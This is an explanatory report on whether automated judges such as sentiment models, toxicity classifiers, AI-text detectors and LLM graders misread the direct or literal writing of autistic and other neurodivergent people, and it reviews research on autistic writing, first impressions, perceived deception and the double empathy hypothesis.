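# Do language models misjudge neurodivergent communication when assessing tone, credibility or hostility?

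## What is being judged, and what kinds of software do the judging?

Software now scores much of what people write for politeness, trustworthiness and threat. Websites use the scores to hide comments, employers to sort applicants, and AI companies to train chatbots. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do much of this scoring, and older, smaller programs do the rest. Language models learn to predict and produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. Autistic people often write in a direct, literal or detailed way that other readers can take badly. If any of these programs scores a blunt writer worse than a tactful one who makes the same point, it could put autistic people at a disadvantage.

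Suppose a manager writes to a colleague, "Is the report done?", and the colleague answers, "Sections one to four are done. You did not say which version you need." One manager would find the answer helpful because it gives the exact state of the work and identifies the missing information. Another would find it rude because it has no greeting and the second sentence sounds like blame. Someone who wanted a yes or no might call it evasive.

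"Rude" is a judgement of tone, meaning how the manner of a message comes across. "Evasive" is a judgement of credibility, meaning whether the reader believes the writer is honest and competent (or, with a student's essay, is the writer at all). A judgement of hostility goes further, to whether the writer wants to attack, threaten or demean somebody. A manager who took "You did not say" as a deliberate dig would be partly making this judgement. People can usually separate the three, for example by recognising that a curt colleague can be truthful. An automated judge, meaning any software that scores or labels a person's text, may not separate them at all, and some score rude and hateful remarks on the same scale.

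### Autism and neurotype

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour or narrow, intense interests. "Neurodivergent" is a broader term for anyone whose mind works differently from most people's, for example because of autism, ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) or dyslexia (a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling). "Neurotypical" is its opposite, though in most studies it means only "not autistic". A neurotype is the group a person belongs to, such as autistic or non-autistic.

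Autistic people vary widely in how they communicate. In the long-term studies that de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, between 35 and 46 per cent of adults with a childhood diagnosis were minimally speaking. Other autistic adults match or outscore non-autistic adults on vocabulary tests. Research on autistic people's writing draws almost entirely on fluent writers, namely students, bloggers and people who post on forums. Most are also men, as Merken, Deliens and Geelhand (2025) point out in *Brief Report—Written Personal Narratives of Autistic and Non-autistic Women*. The research therefore describes the writing of only part of the autistic population, though writing may matter a lot to that part. In *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns*, four months of smartphone records showed that autistic adults preferred written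 to spoken communication.

### How autistic people write

Researchers have documented a preference for literal language fairly well, but mostly in how autistic people understand language rather than how they write it. De Marchena and colleagues give the example of a patient who hears "Where are we on that goal?" and answers with a physical location. Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, used short videos to test whether people understand implied answers. In one, a character asks, "Did you hear what the police said?", another replies that lots of trains were going past, and the participant has to work out that the answer is no. In an earlier version of the test, autistic adults were about six times as likely as others to choose "don't know" over the correct answer. When the researchers removed the "don't know" option, the same people got most of those items right, which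 suggested a preference for certainty more than an inability to infer meaning. In the 2022 study, Wilson and Bishop tried to confirm this with 102 autistic and 109 non-autistic adults by showing that confidence dropped much further than accuracy. Instead, both were lower in the autistic group to a similar extent, and the differences were subtle. These results give little support to the idea that autistic people take everything literally.

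The evidence on directness is thinner and comes mainly from autistic people's own reports. One participant in *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, a qualitative study of young adults, observed that neurotypical people "tend to seek out hidden meanings in our words", while autistic people want others to be direct. Participants often worried about "seeming rude". De Marchena and colleagues give a specific example: many autistic people consider it polite to ask questions that confirm a shared understanding, but non-autistic people often take those questions as rude, difficult or a challenge to authority. The colleague's remark about the version of the report is similar to such a question.

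In *Electronic communication in autism spectrum conditions*, a letter to a journal, Livingston, Ashwin and Shah (2020) describe a pattern they noticed in the emails they received while booking research appointments. They had sent identical invitations to autistic and non-autistic adults, and the groups were broadly alike in age, gender and IQ, so the replies made a rough natural comparison. Autistic participants left out social niceties and preamble. They gave arrival times such as 14:08 and sometimes described a location by map coordinates, which matched neurotypical participants never did. They also corrected the researchers' grammar, reported broken links in the researchers' email signatures, and wrote again to correct typing errors in their own earlier messages.

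The letter also reports that the emails were equally polite and kept strongly to formal address ("Dear Dr"). If that is right, an autistic person's email may be courteous without being warm, and a judge that treats courtesy and warmth as the same thing will misread it. But the letter is weak evidence. It calls its observations "largely anecdotal" and gives no counts, and the researchers knew who was autistic when they formed their impressions. The emails were also written to arrange laboratory visits, so they may not show how people write to friends or argue on a forum. The letter explains that a proper study would be awkward to run because participants who had consented to an analysis of their emails would probably write them differently.

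The gap remains six years later. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, call the amount of descriptive research on autistic style surprisingly small. Most of the literature deals with diagnosis, children and speech, and its vocabulary is clinical. The diagnostic manuals tell clinicians to look for language that is "formal", "rigid", "repetitive" or "pedantic".

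Researchers who count features of writing have mostly measured vocabulary and complexity. *Analysis of Autistic Adolescents' Essays Using Computer Techniques* (Chojnicka and Wawer, 2024) compared 195 short stories by autistic teenagers with 138 by their peers, all from a national Polish exam. The autistic students used fewer positive words, about 12 per story against 17, even after the researchers adjusted for their stories being shorter. The groups did not differ in their use of negative words. The autistic students' language was also more concrete, with fewer verbs for thoughts and feelings. Trained examiners gave the two groups nearly the same average marks (11.3 and 11.5), whereas a program that counted positive words would have ranked the groups differently. The exam set the two groups slightly different topics, which may explain some of the gap in wording.

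A similar flatness appears among adults. In *How User Condition Affects Community Dynamics in a Forum on Autism*, Samory, Pizzi and Peserico (2017) analysed Wrong Planet, a large forum where members can state their diagnosis. Autistic members' posts were less emotionally charged and less positive than neurotypical members' posts. However, the study compared 2,254 members who reported an Asperger's diagnosis with only 107 neurotypical members. Neurotypical people who join an autism forum are also probably there to give or get support.

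Several groups have found autistic writing to be more complex. *When autistic writing is superior to neurotypical writing* (Caldwell-Harris and Posner, 2024) found that 30 autistic bloggers used longer words, longer sentences and rarer vocabulary than 30 matched non-autistic bloggers, though the researchers add that the autistic people who choose to blog may be the skilled writers. *Comparing narrative writing of autistic and non-autistic College students* (Shevchuk-Hill and colleagues, 2022) found that stories by 19 autistic students had a higher reading level and fewer grammatical errors than those by 23 non-autistic students, but the researchers judged the stories more similar than different overall.

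That verdict also fits the largest dataset, *SMHD*. Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) collected posts from Reddit users who had reported any of nine diagnoses, including autism and ADHD, and matched these users with others who had posted in the same forums. They removed every post about mental health, leaving only ordinary conversation, and counted words in standard psychological categories. Autistic users wrote slightly longer sentences, said "I" a little more and used slightly fewer positive words. The gap for "I" and similar words was 0.17 standard deviations. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 93 per cent, so nobody could identify an autistic writer from that difference.

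An automated judge might easily mistake emphatic writing, with capitals, absolutes ("always", "never") and repetition, for anger. No published study seems to show that this style is typical of autistic people. Cohan and colleagues found no significant difference for anger words, swearing or words of certainty in any of their nine groups. Samory and colleagues expected autistic forum members to repeat themselves, but found that they wrote the least repetitive posts on the forum. Neither team counted capital letters. Some autistic people certainly write emphatically, as do many other people, and a judge that mistakes emphasis for hostility would treat all of them unfairly.

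### ADHD and dyslexia

Evidence on other conditions is even scarcer, and little of it concerns directness or tone. In *Exploring the Behavior of Users With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder on Twitter* (2023), Chen, Jeong and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over the tweets of 3,135 people who said they had ADHD and 3,223 who had not said so. It labelled the ADHD group's tweets as confused or annoyed more often and gave them higher scores for anger. Chen and colleagues treat the scores as measures of the users' feelings. But the ADHD group also tweeted a lot about failing to concentrate and not sleeping, so the result could reflect mood or subject matter as easily as style. It therefore cannot show that the classifier misread anyone.

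Where people write also affects how they write. *Mirroring Minds* (2026) compared thousands of users of Reddit's ADHD and autism forums and found that the ADHD group used more words about time, a gap of 0.76 standard deviations. When members of that group posted in the autism forum, their use of such words fell by 0.70, so most of what looked like an ADHD trait depended on the forum.

In *Detecting ADHD through natural language processing and stylometric analysis of adolescent narratives*, teenagers with ADHD wrote shorter texts than a control group. According to research summarised in *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language*, spelling errors persist in adults with dyslexia, but their ideas and organisation do not seem to suffer, at least on short tasks without time pressure. However, *Reactivity of the triple task on writing processes and product* cites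 studies in which students with dyslexia wrote shorter or lower-rated essays. Wilson and Bishop also tested adults with reading difficulties, who did worse on grammar but no differently on implied meaning, the reverse of the autistic pattern. So a finding about autistic writers does not transfer to dyslexic ones, and penalising bad spelling is quite different from penalising bluntness.

### How a text becomes a score

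The simplest automated judge is a sentiment model built on a word list. Chojnicka and Wawer used a list of 5,421 words, each marked positive or negative, counted the matches in each story and divided the count by the story's length. VADER, the tool that Samory and colleagues used, adds rules to such a list, including one that gives an emotional word more weight when it is typed in capitals. It returns the proportions of positive, negative and neutral content and an overall score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A model that only counts listed words would score "The plan failed because the budget was wrong" as negative because it contains "failed" and "wrong", however calmly the writer meant it.

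Other sentiment models learn from examples. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used was trained on Reddit comments that people had sorted by emotion. It gives each new tweet a score for every emotion, with the scores summing to 1, and labels the tweet with the highest-scoring emotion. A tweet that scores 0.40 for annoyance and 0.38 for confusion is therefore labeled as annoyance, and the label doesn't show how close the scores were.

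A toxicity classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely people are to see a text as rude, hateful or abusive. Its developers pay raters to label many thousands of comments, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. For a new comment, the model adds up the weighted evidence into a single number, $z$, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, usually with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When the evidence balances, $z$ is 0 and the score is 0.5; when $z$ is 2, the score is about 0.88. The score is a prediction of how the raters would have reacted, and the procedure does not measure what the writer meant.

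AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text, are often trained on examples of human and machine text. Chambers and Kelley studied one that OpenAI released in 2019. It returns a probability and labels the text "Fake" if the probability is above 0.5 and "Real" otherwise. Discussions of such tools often mention two measurements, perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word. It is $e$ raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Chambers and Kelley calculated burstiness as the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean. Machine text tends to be low on both. In their collection of about 60,000 Reddit posts, those from autism forums scored marginally higher than the rest on both measures. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector cannot produce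 a copied source, so an accused student has no document to compare with their own work.

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade, compare or label text. For example, it might be given the instruction "Rate the professionalism of this reply from 1 to 5", followed by the colleague's message about the report. The model then produces a number, often with a written explanation. Some developers instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 0.6 to "3" and 0.4 to "4", they record 3.4. Others show the model two replies and have it pick the better one. LLM judges need no specially labelled examples, so they are easy to set up for any quality that can be named, but the instruction leaves most of the standard unstated. It might not specify whether "professionalism" includes a greeting, for instance, in which case the model's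 training determines the answer without anybody having decided it.

These scores have no effect until somebody uses them to make a decision. A forum might, for example, hide every comment that scores above 0.8. If a blunt manner adds 0.05 to a score, most blunt comments will be unaffected, but the few just below the threshold will be hidden. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that a judge wrongly flags. A score of 0.8 need not mean that 80 per cent of such comments are abusive, and Chambers and Kelley warn that people who take a detector's probability as its certainty can be misled. In competitive settings, the threshold depends on the other entrants. If an employer interviews the top ten of 200 applicants, a small deduction can lose someone the interview without any visible flag.

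### Where automated judges work

Online platforms moderate with software that scores comments and messages, then hides them, delays them or sends them to a human moderator. In hiring, software ranks cover letters and written interview answers, sometimes for qualities such as enthusiasm or communication skill that are mostly matters of tone. Schools use software to grade essays and check for suspected cheating. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used AI-text detectors regularly. Chatbot companies run classifiers on users' messages to look for threats, abuse and attempted misuse, and may warn or ban users as a result.

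The last use, training chatbots, is less visible and has wider effects. Developers collect preference data (human choices between model answers) and use it to build a scoring model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Increasingly, an LLM judge makes some of these choices. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. The software is grading another program's writing, so no autistic person directly loses a job or an essay mark. But if the scoring model marks down plain answers, the chatbot will learn to avoid them, and developers may later use the same chatbot to judge people's writing.

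### Mention and manner

Two kinds of bias could hurt autistic people in all these settings, and they need separate tests. Identity-term bias is a worse score given because a text mentions a group. An example would be a classifier rating "I am an autistic baker" as more toxic than "I am a left-handed baker", since only the word describing the baker differs. A style penalty is a worse score given for how something is said when the content is the same. An example would be a judge rating "The date in your second paragraph is wrong; it should be 1987" as less helpful than a version that adds praise and an apology. This penalty can affect a text that never mentions autism.

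Most audits have measured the first kind, which is much easier to test. A researcher can swap one word in a template and run the judge again, whereas rewriting a message in another style without altering its content takes care, and others may dispute whether the content stayed the same. A clean result on the first test is not evidence about the second. A model could pass every word-swap test, including those that use the word "autistic", and still mark down the emails that Livingston and colleagues described.

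### Misjudged by what standard?

Calling a reply misjudged requires a reference standard, which is the reading treated as correct. The writer's intent is an obvious candidate. The colleague who wrote "You did not say which version you need" wanted to supply the right version, so a judge that labels the message hostile is wrong. But only the writer knows for certain what they intended, and people who send threats have good reason to deny hostile intent. A message can also hurt someone when the writer didn't mean it to.

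A typical reader's reaction is easier to collect. A team shows the message to a panel and takes the average or majority verdict, which is also how developers label the training examples for a toxicity classifier. If most of the panel dislikes bluntness, a classifier that penalizes it equally will agree with the panel and count as accurate. A team that checks the classifier only against the panel will therefore never find the style penalty.

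The third candidate is the reading of people who share the writer's neurotype. Autistic readers might well find the colleague's reply clear and considerate. The double empathy problem proposes that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and if so, there is some reason to consult autistic readers. They won't all agree, because autistic people vary so much, and a real threat is still a threat even if a reader of the same neurotype dismisses it. Adding a second panel helps show disagreement that the first panel's average hides.

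The right standard depends on the job. A forum moderator has good reason to care how readers will take a comment, whatever its author meant. An employer screening for honesty has much weaker reason to rely on a panel's impression, because an honest answer can seem evasive to most readers. An AI-text detector is meant to determine whether a student wrote an essay, which is a question of fact that doesn't depend on a panel's opinion of the prose.

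## Do people misread autistic speakers, and is the misreading mutual?

A panel's reaction is a poor guide to what autistic writers mean if panels regularly misread autistic people. Psychologists have tested this mostly with speech and video, where it is fairly clear that autistic people make a worse first impression on strangers. The evidence on text, the only input many automated judges receive, is thinner and partly contradictory. It is also unclear whether autistic people read one another any better, which matters to anyone planning to add autistic readers to a panel.

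### First impressions from ten seconds of speech

*Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments. For the first, the researchers filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults giving a one-minute mock audition for a reality or game show. The groups were similar in age and IQ, and each included 17 men. The researchers took the first ten seconds of each audition after any introduction and prepared it in five formats: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image and a written transcript.

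The raters were 214 undergraduates who did not know that the study concerned autism. Each rated all 40 people in only one format, so those who read the transcripts had not seen the faces. The raters scored every speaker from 0 to 3 on ten items. Six were traits: attractiveness, awkwardness, intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness and dominance. The other four were whether the rater would live near the person, sit next to them, start a conversation with them or spend free time with them.

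Autistic speakers averaged 1.46 and non-autistic speakers 1.76. Scores varied so little within each group that the gap is about two standard deviations, and very few autistic speakers can have scored as well as the average non-autistic one. The gap was widest for awkwardness, and a still image was enough to produce it. The groups did not differ significantly on intelligence or trustworthiness.

Among the students who read transcripts, the overall gap shrank to 0.29 standard deviations ($d$) and was no longer statistically significant ($p$ = 0.32, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about a third of the time if the two groups were the same). Sasson and colleagues conclude that "style, not substance" drives the bad impressions. If so, a program that reads only text might treat autistic people more fairly than a human interviewer would, because faces and voices would not affect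 its judgments.

But the study was too small to rule out a difference. With 20 speakers in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval around that 0.29 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for the autistic speakers' words to a disadvantage that most psychologists would call large. If the true gap were exactly 0.29, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would have required nearly 190 speakers per group. Having 214 raters doesn't solve this, because Sasson and colleagues compared the average scores of 40 speakers, and extra raters only make each speaker's average more precise.

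The experiment gives good evidence that format matters. The gap varied significantly across the five formats, and the autistic speakers' average rose from 1.36 in video with sound to 1.59 in transcripts. Text seems to remove much of the disadvantage, though perhaps not all.

*The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* (Logos, Lim and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of job interviews with similar findings. Observers thought the 18 non-autistic candidates were more confident and effective communicators when they watched the video than when they read the transcript. Video did not improve their impressions of the 14 autistic candidates. Part of the gap may therefore arise because non-autistic people are judged more favourably for how they look and sound, which a judge that only reads text cannot see or hear.

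Sasson and colleagues use "style" to mean voice, face and posture. In writing, style means word choice, directness and level of detail, all of which remained in the transcripts. But ten seconds of a mock audition give a speaker little chance to be blunt, since nobody has asked a question, made a mistake or expected a greeting. A remark like "You did not say which version you need" only comes up in a reply. The transcript result is mildly reassuring about what autistic people say when they introduce themselves, but we can infer very little from it about how readers take their emails.

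### Transcripts of children

Transcripts have produced a different result with children. *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults* (Boucher, Lukacs and colleagues, 2023) used the same five formats with 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic children aged 6 to 11, who talked about their favourite things. The children were rated by 346 students. Students who read transcripts judged the autistic children more awkward, less trustworthy and less likeable, and were less willing to imagine spending time with them. They did not judge the autistic children significantly more aggressive, but students who heard the children or saw them moving did. This suggests that the autistic children's words alone made them seem somewhat less credible and likeable, but not hostile.

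Non-autistic children may react similarly. McGuinness, Abbot-Smith and Gambi (2024), in *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself*, describe an earlier study in which 6- to 9-year-olds were less keen to befriend or play with autistic children, whether they watched silent video, listened to a recording or had only a transcript.

These results don't establish that text protects autistic adults but not autistic children, because the two teams ran different tests. Boucher and colleagues compared the scores that each student gave to the two groups of children. This shows that other students would probably react in the same way to the same 30 children, but not to other autistic children. Two or three unusual transcripts could account for the whole gap. Sasson and colleagues compared speakers, which is the stricter test when there are so few of them. A small but real disadvantage in text could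 easily be statistically significant in the first test but not in the second, so the results may not conflict.

The transcripts were also very different from ordinary writing. Boucher and colleagues kept every "umm", false start and mispronunciation. They suggest that readers may have noticed repetition or incoherent stories, both of which other researchers have found more often in autistic children's speech. People can edit out all of these features when they write something like a cover letter.

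### Honest speakers who seemed deceptive

Judgements of honesty, unlike ratings of awkwardness, can be checked against the facts. For *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (2021), Lim, Young and Brewer left each speaker in a room with an envelope containing $20, then interviewed them about it on camera. The speakers knew that viewers would suspect them of taking the money, but they had been told to leave it alone and answer every question truthfully. All 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic speakers in the final set correctly said they had not taken it. Then 1,410 adults each watched one interview, typically about two minutes long, and rated either how truthful or how credible the speaker was.

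Viewers rated the autistic speakers as more deceptive, by 0.86 points on a scale from 2 to 12. They also rated these speakers as less competent (by 2.49 points on a scale from 5 to 35) and as having worse character (by 1.91 points on a scale from 6 to 42), but the difference in how caring they seemed was not significant. Nobody had taken the money, so the extra suspicion was mistaken.

Lim and colleagues expected five behaviours to explain the error: looking away, repetitive movements, flat emotional expression, poor give-and-take in conversation and taking figures of speech literally. Two coders checked every video for these behaviours. None of the five differed significantly between the groups, and none explained the gap in perceived deception. With so few speakers, the study could have missed modest differences. For example, autistic speakers looked away 35 per cent of the time, compared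 with 29 per cent for the others.

However, six trainee psychologists who did not know the diagnoses thought the autistic speakers were more likely to have some mental health or developmental condition. This impression statistically accounted for the speakers' lower ratings for competence and character, but not for their higher ratings for deception, whose cause remains unknown.

It is hard to tell how much of this would carry over to a written statement. When Lim and colleagues asked viewers to explain their ratings of truthfulness, 28 per cent mentioned the speaker's gaze and 15 per cent mentioned repetitive movements. Only 2 of the 713 mentioned literal language. People don't always know what swayed them, and the coded gaze did not predict the ratings, but nothing here suggests that the speakers' wording lowered their ratings. The two groups of speakers may also have differed in education,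 which could explain some of the gap in perceived competence. All the non-autistic speakers were university students, while the autistic speakers came from a research database and a psychology practice, and Lim and colleagues had no record of their education.

The setting may matter as much as the speaker. Lim and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses as credible as non-autistic ones. Those witnesses were describing a simulated first-aid incident and had no obvious reason to lie. Trustworthiness ratings also did not differ between autistic and non-autistic people auditioning for a game show, who had no obvious reason to lie either. If this explanation is right, autistic people are most at risk of being wrongly judged dishonest when someone is already looking for dishonesty, such as a teacher who suspects a student of cheating.

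In their forensic interview study, Logos and colleagues had 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults join an online chat about hacking, in which a researcher posted scripted messages as the other members. They then questioned each participant over video in the style of a police interview and compared the groups on 19 measures of behaviour.

Three of the 19 comparisons showed a difference. Autistic participants paused for longer (1.38 seconds on average, against 1.20) and took sarcasm and figures of speech literally more often (0.79 against 0.31, on a scale up to 6). They also varied their pitch more, whereas diagnostic descriptions lead people to expect a monotone. With 19 comparisons, a few will probably look significant by chance, and none of the three differences remained significant after correcting for this.

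A transcript would lose the pauses and the pitch, leaving only the literal interpretation. The coders recorded almost no rude or inappropriate remarks from either group (fewer than one per ten interviews), and the groups did not differ in how far they strayed from the question or how much they remembered. Logos and colleagues did not have anyone rate the interviews, so they don't know whether the small differences would sway an observer. But if autistic adults sound rude or evasive in interviews like these, it is probably not because they say ruder or more evasive things.

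### The double empathy hypothesis

Psychologists have traditionally attributed such misunderstandings to the autistic person, who supposedly struggles to work out what others think and feel. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed that the difficulty runs in both directions. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) quotes his description of it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". In other words, autistic and non-autistic people express themselves differently and expect different things from a conversation, so each misreads the other. Because non-autistic people are the majority, their expectations are treated as good manners and the autistic person gets the blame.

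If Milton is right, non-autistic people should misread autistic people, and two people of the same neurotype should generally understand each other better than a mixed pair. Sasson's and Lim's results fit the first prediction, but they don't show whether autistic observers would have done better, because neither team compared autistic with non-autistic raters.

Studies that did make this comparison disagree. McGuinness and colleagues describe one in which autistic and non-autistic adults gave autistic speakers similar ratings for traits such as assertiveness, but only the non-autistic raters let those traits affect whether they wanted to meet the speaker again. In another, autistic and non-autistic teenagers both rated autistic speakers lower, and the autistic teenagers gave harsher ratings for awkwardness.

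McGuinness and colleagues played scripted conversations to 36 autistic and 36 non-autistic children aged 9 to 13. In some, one speaker replied off topic, for example by answering a remark about a new restaurant with a worry about overdue library books. In others, the reply was relevant but delayed. Both groups were less keen to chat with or befriend speakers who replied in either way. Yet the autistic children gave more off-topic replies than the non-autistic children, so people do not necessarily like their own habits in others. The experiment did not test bluntness, though, which is quite different from irrelevance.

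Boucher and colleagues found a hint of the opposite. Among their non-autistic students, those with more autistic traits showed less bias against the autistic children, while those who rated their own social skills highly showed more. Both correlations were modest (−0.28 and 0.31), but they suggest that a panel of socially confident people would be a poor choice for judging autistic speakers.

### Passing a story along a chain

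The most direct test of the hypothesis uses a diffusion chain, a controlled version of the party game in which a message passes from person to person. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic and three alternated between the two. Participants knew which kind of chain they were in.

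A researcher read the first person in the chain a short story about a bear's surreal adventure, then left the room. The second person came in, heard the story from the first, and retold it to the third once the first had left. This continued until the eighth person told the story to an empty room. Participants waited in separate rooms so that they couldn't overhear. The story contained 30 scorable details, and each person's score was the number they passed on. Each person also rated their rapport with their neighbours in the chain.

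The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, averaging 13.0 and 12.4 details per person respectively. The mixed chains averaged 8.9, and rapport was generally lower in them. Many readers took this as strong support for Milton, concluding that autistic people communicate well with each other and that difficulties arise when autistic and non-autistic people talk to each other.

Crompton and colleagues report a "steeper decline" in the mixed chains, but in their own regression the mixed chains start with far fewer details and then lose them more slowly. For a person at position $k$, the regression predicts about $22.1 - 2.15k$ details in a non-autistic chain and $16.1 - 1.58k$ in a mixed one. That gives 20 details against 14.5 at the first position, and 4.9 against 3.4 at the eighth.

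To account for the mixed chains' poor start, Crompton and colleagues recalculated each score as a percentage of what the first person in that chain had passed on. The mixed chains still had the lowest average, at 52 per cent, compared with 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones. But the rate of loss per step did not differ significantly between the three types of chain.

All the mixed chains began with a non-autistic person, so the retellings of three non-autistic people limited how much of the story the 21 participants after them could pass on. Those three may have had poor memories. Crompton and colleagues suggest that they might have been anxious, or have simplified the story because they knew the next listener was autistic. That would still be a problem between neurotypes, but a different one from autistic and non-autistic people failing to understand each other.

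*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) was a later and much larger study. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. It involved 311 people in chains of six, at three universities in Scotland, England and Texas. Half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person. Each chain passed along a factual passage as well as a story, and about a third of the participants were not told the others' neurotype.

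This time the mixed chains passed on as much as the others. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The story data were about 8 times as probable under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it, and the factual passage data were 125 times as probable. This is much better evidence of no difference than the transcript result from Sasson and colleagues, which only failed to find a difference. Details of the story did fade slightly faster in autistic chains than in non-autistic ones ($p$ = 0.042), which the researchers had not predicted.

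The 2025 team suggests that the result may have changed because its participants differed more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and these mismatches might have masked the effect of neurotype. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that the earlier result depended on a handful of people. The finding that autistic people pass information to each other about as well as non-autistic people do has held up. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, a follow-up that used mainly visual and spatial material, found the same.

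Rapport followed a different pattern. On a 500-point scale, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and about 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Listeners' ratings showed a similar but weaker pattern. The double empathy hypothesis predicts lower rapport only in mixed chains, but ratings in autistic chains were about as low. Crompton and colleagues conclude that autistic and non-autistic people build rapport equally well with their own neurotype, but the storytellers' ratings contradict this.

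Neither study tested how people interpret tone. Retelling a story shows whether facts get across, but a manager could repeat every fact in "Sections one to four are done. You did not say which version you need" and still think the colleague was being rude. The 2025 result is good evidence that mixed pairs can exchange information, but it doesn't show whether they judge each other's tone correctly.

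### Telling people that a speaker is autistic

Knowing that somebody is autistic seems to change how others judge them. After the viewers in the envelope study gave their ratings, Lim and colleagues told them to suppose that the speaker had autism, described the condition in a sentence and asked them to rate the speaker again. The gap in perceived deception fell from 0.86 points to 0.20 and was no longer significant, and the gap in character ratings fell from 1.91 to 0.48. Viewers still rated autistic speakers 1.57 points lower on competence.

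Lim and colleagues had predicted such an effect. Viewers who see odd behaviour look for a reason, and lying comes easily to mind. If they know the person is autistic, they have another explanation, and lying seems less likely. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mock jurors who knew that a defendant was autistic thought him more honest and less guilty than jurors who did not know.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Viewers rated the same video twice, with one new fact in between, so they could fairly easily guess what the researchers were interested in. Every viewer received the new information, including those who had watched a non-autistic speaker, so the second ratings show what happens when every speaker carries the label. The 2025 chain study compared separate groups of informed and uninformed people and found a small effect. Listeners who knew the teller's neurotype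 rated rapport about 20 points higher out of 500. For tellers, the difference was about 18 points and just missed statistical significance. Knowing the other person's neurotype made no clear difference to how much information was passed on.

Disclosure may also help only with some audiences. In the study of adult raters that McGuinness and colleagues describe, disclosure improved non-autistic raters' impressions of autistic speakers but did not change autistic raters' impressions.

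Disclosing a diagnosis is not an easy remedy for text, either. Crompton and colleagues point out that many autistic adults keep their diagnosis private to avoid discrimination. Adding "I am autistic" to a message could also trigger identity-term bias in a model that would otherwise have reacted only to the writer's style.

### Is double empathy a sound idea?

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that the concept is too poorly defined to support the claims people make for it. They say it has a weak "derivation chain", the steps that lead from a definition to a measure and then to a prediction that data could contradict. They also argue that researchers conflate double empathy with many other ideas, and that nobody should base clinical practice on the concept until it is clearer.

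The critics put their case more plainly in The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us*. They define empathy as feeling what another person feels, and complain that many experiments supposedly about double empathy never measure it. The chain studies are open to this objection, since they measured how well people remembered a story and how well they thought a conversation had gone. The critics also say that the research relies heavily on people's own reports of their experiences and neglects other differences between people, such as gender. They add that some doctors and researchers already claim that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties, a claim for which the critics see no reliable evidence.

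Bollen and van Grunsven reply that the older view that autistic people lack empathy is no better defined. One review found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. Common tests also measure empathy by non-autistic ways of showing it, such as eye contact, so an autistic person can score badly for expressing it differently. Bollen and van Grunsven argue that autistic people's own accounts count as evidence, and that describing autistic people as lacking empathy has harmed them.

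This complaint about double standards is fair, but weaknesses in the rival theory don't make the case for double empathy strong, and the harm that theory has done isn't evidence for double empathy either. Bollen and van Grunsven themselves say the double empathy hypothesis is at an early stage.

They suggest that masking could explain the evidence of misunderstanding between autistic people. Autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic norms, and many learn to mask, which means hiding autistic behaviour and imitating what others expect. Two autistic people who are both masking may therefore have no advantage in understanding each other over an autistic and a non-autistic person.

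*All the workplace is a stage* (Reed and Vogus, 2026) develops this idea with an example from Reed's work. Reed, who is autistic, opened a meeting with friendly small talk because she had learned that meetings go better that way. Her colleague, also autistic and under pressure, gave one-word answers and went straight to the problem. Reed took the short answers as dismissive. She suspects that her colleague found the friendliness inefficient and the follow-up questions accusatory.

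Reed and Vogus acknowledge that one anecdote proves nothing. The masking explanation also risks making the hypothesis impossible to refute, because whenever an autistic pair gets on badly, masking can be blamed. Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they vary the pressure to mask and check whether autistic pairs do better when it is lower. Reed and Vogus propose similar experiments, in which researchers would manipulate what participants believe a workplace expects of them.

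According to Bollen and van Grunsven, even critics of the hypothesis accept that evidence supports one part of it, that non-autistic people have difficulty empathising with autistic people. The dispute is mainly about whether autistic people do better with each other, and whether "empathy" is the right name for what goes wrong.

### What a majority reading can show

A mostly non-autistic panel's reaction is weak evidence of what an autistic writer intended, whether or not the double empathy hypothesis is right. If it is right, the panel will misread some autistic writers because it expects a different way of writing. If it is wrong, and the whole difficulty lies in how autistic people express themselves, the panel will still take offence at messages whose writers meant none. An evaluation team therefore doesn't have to settle this dispute before choosing a reference standard.

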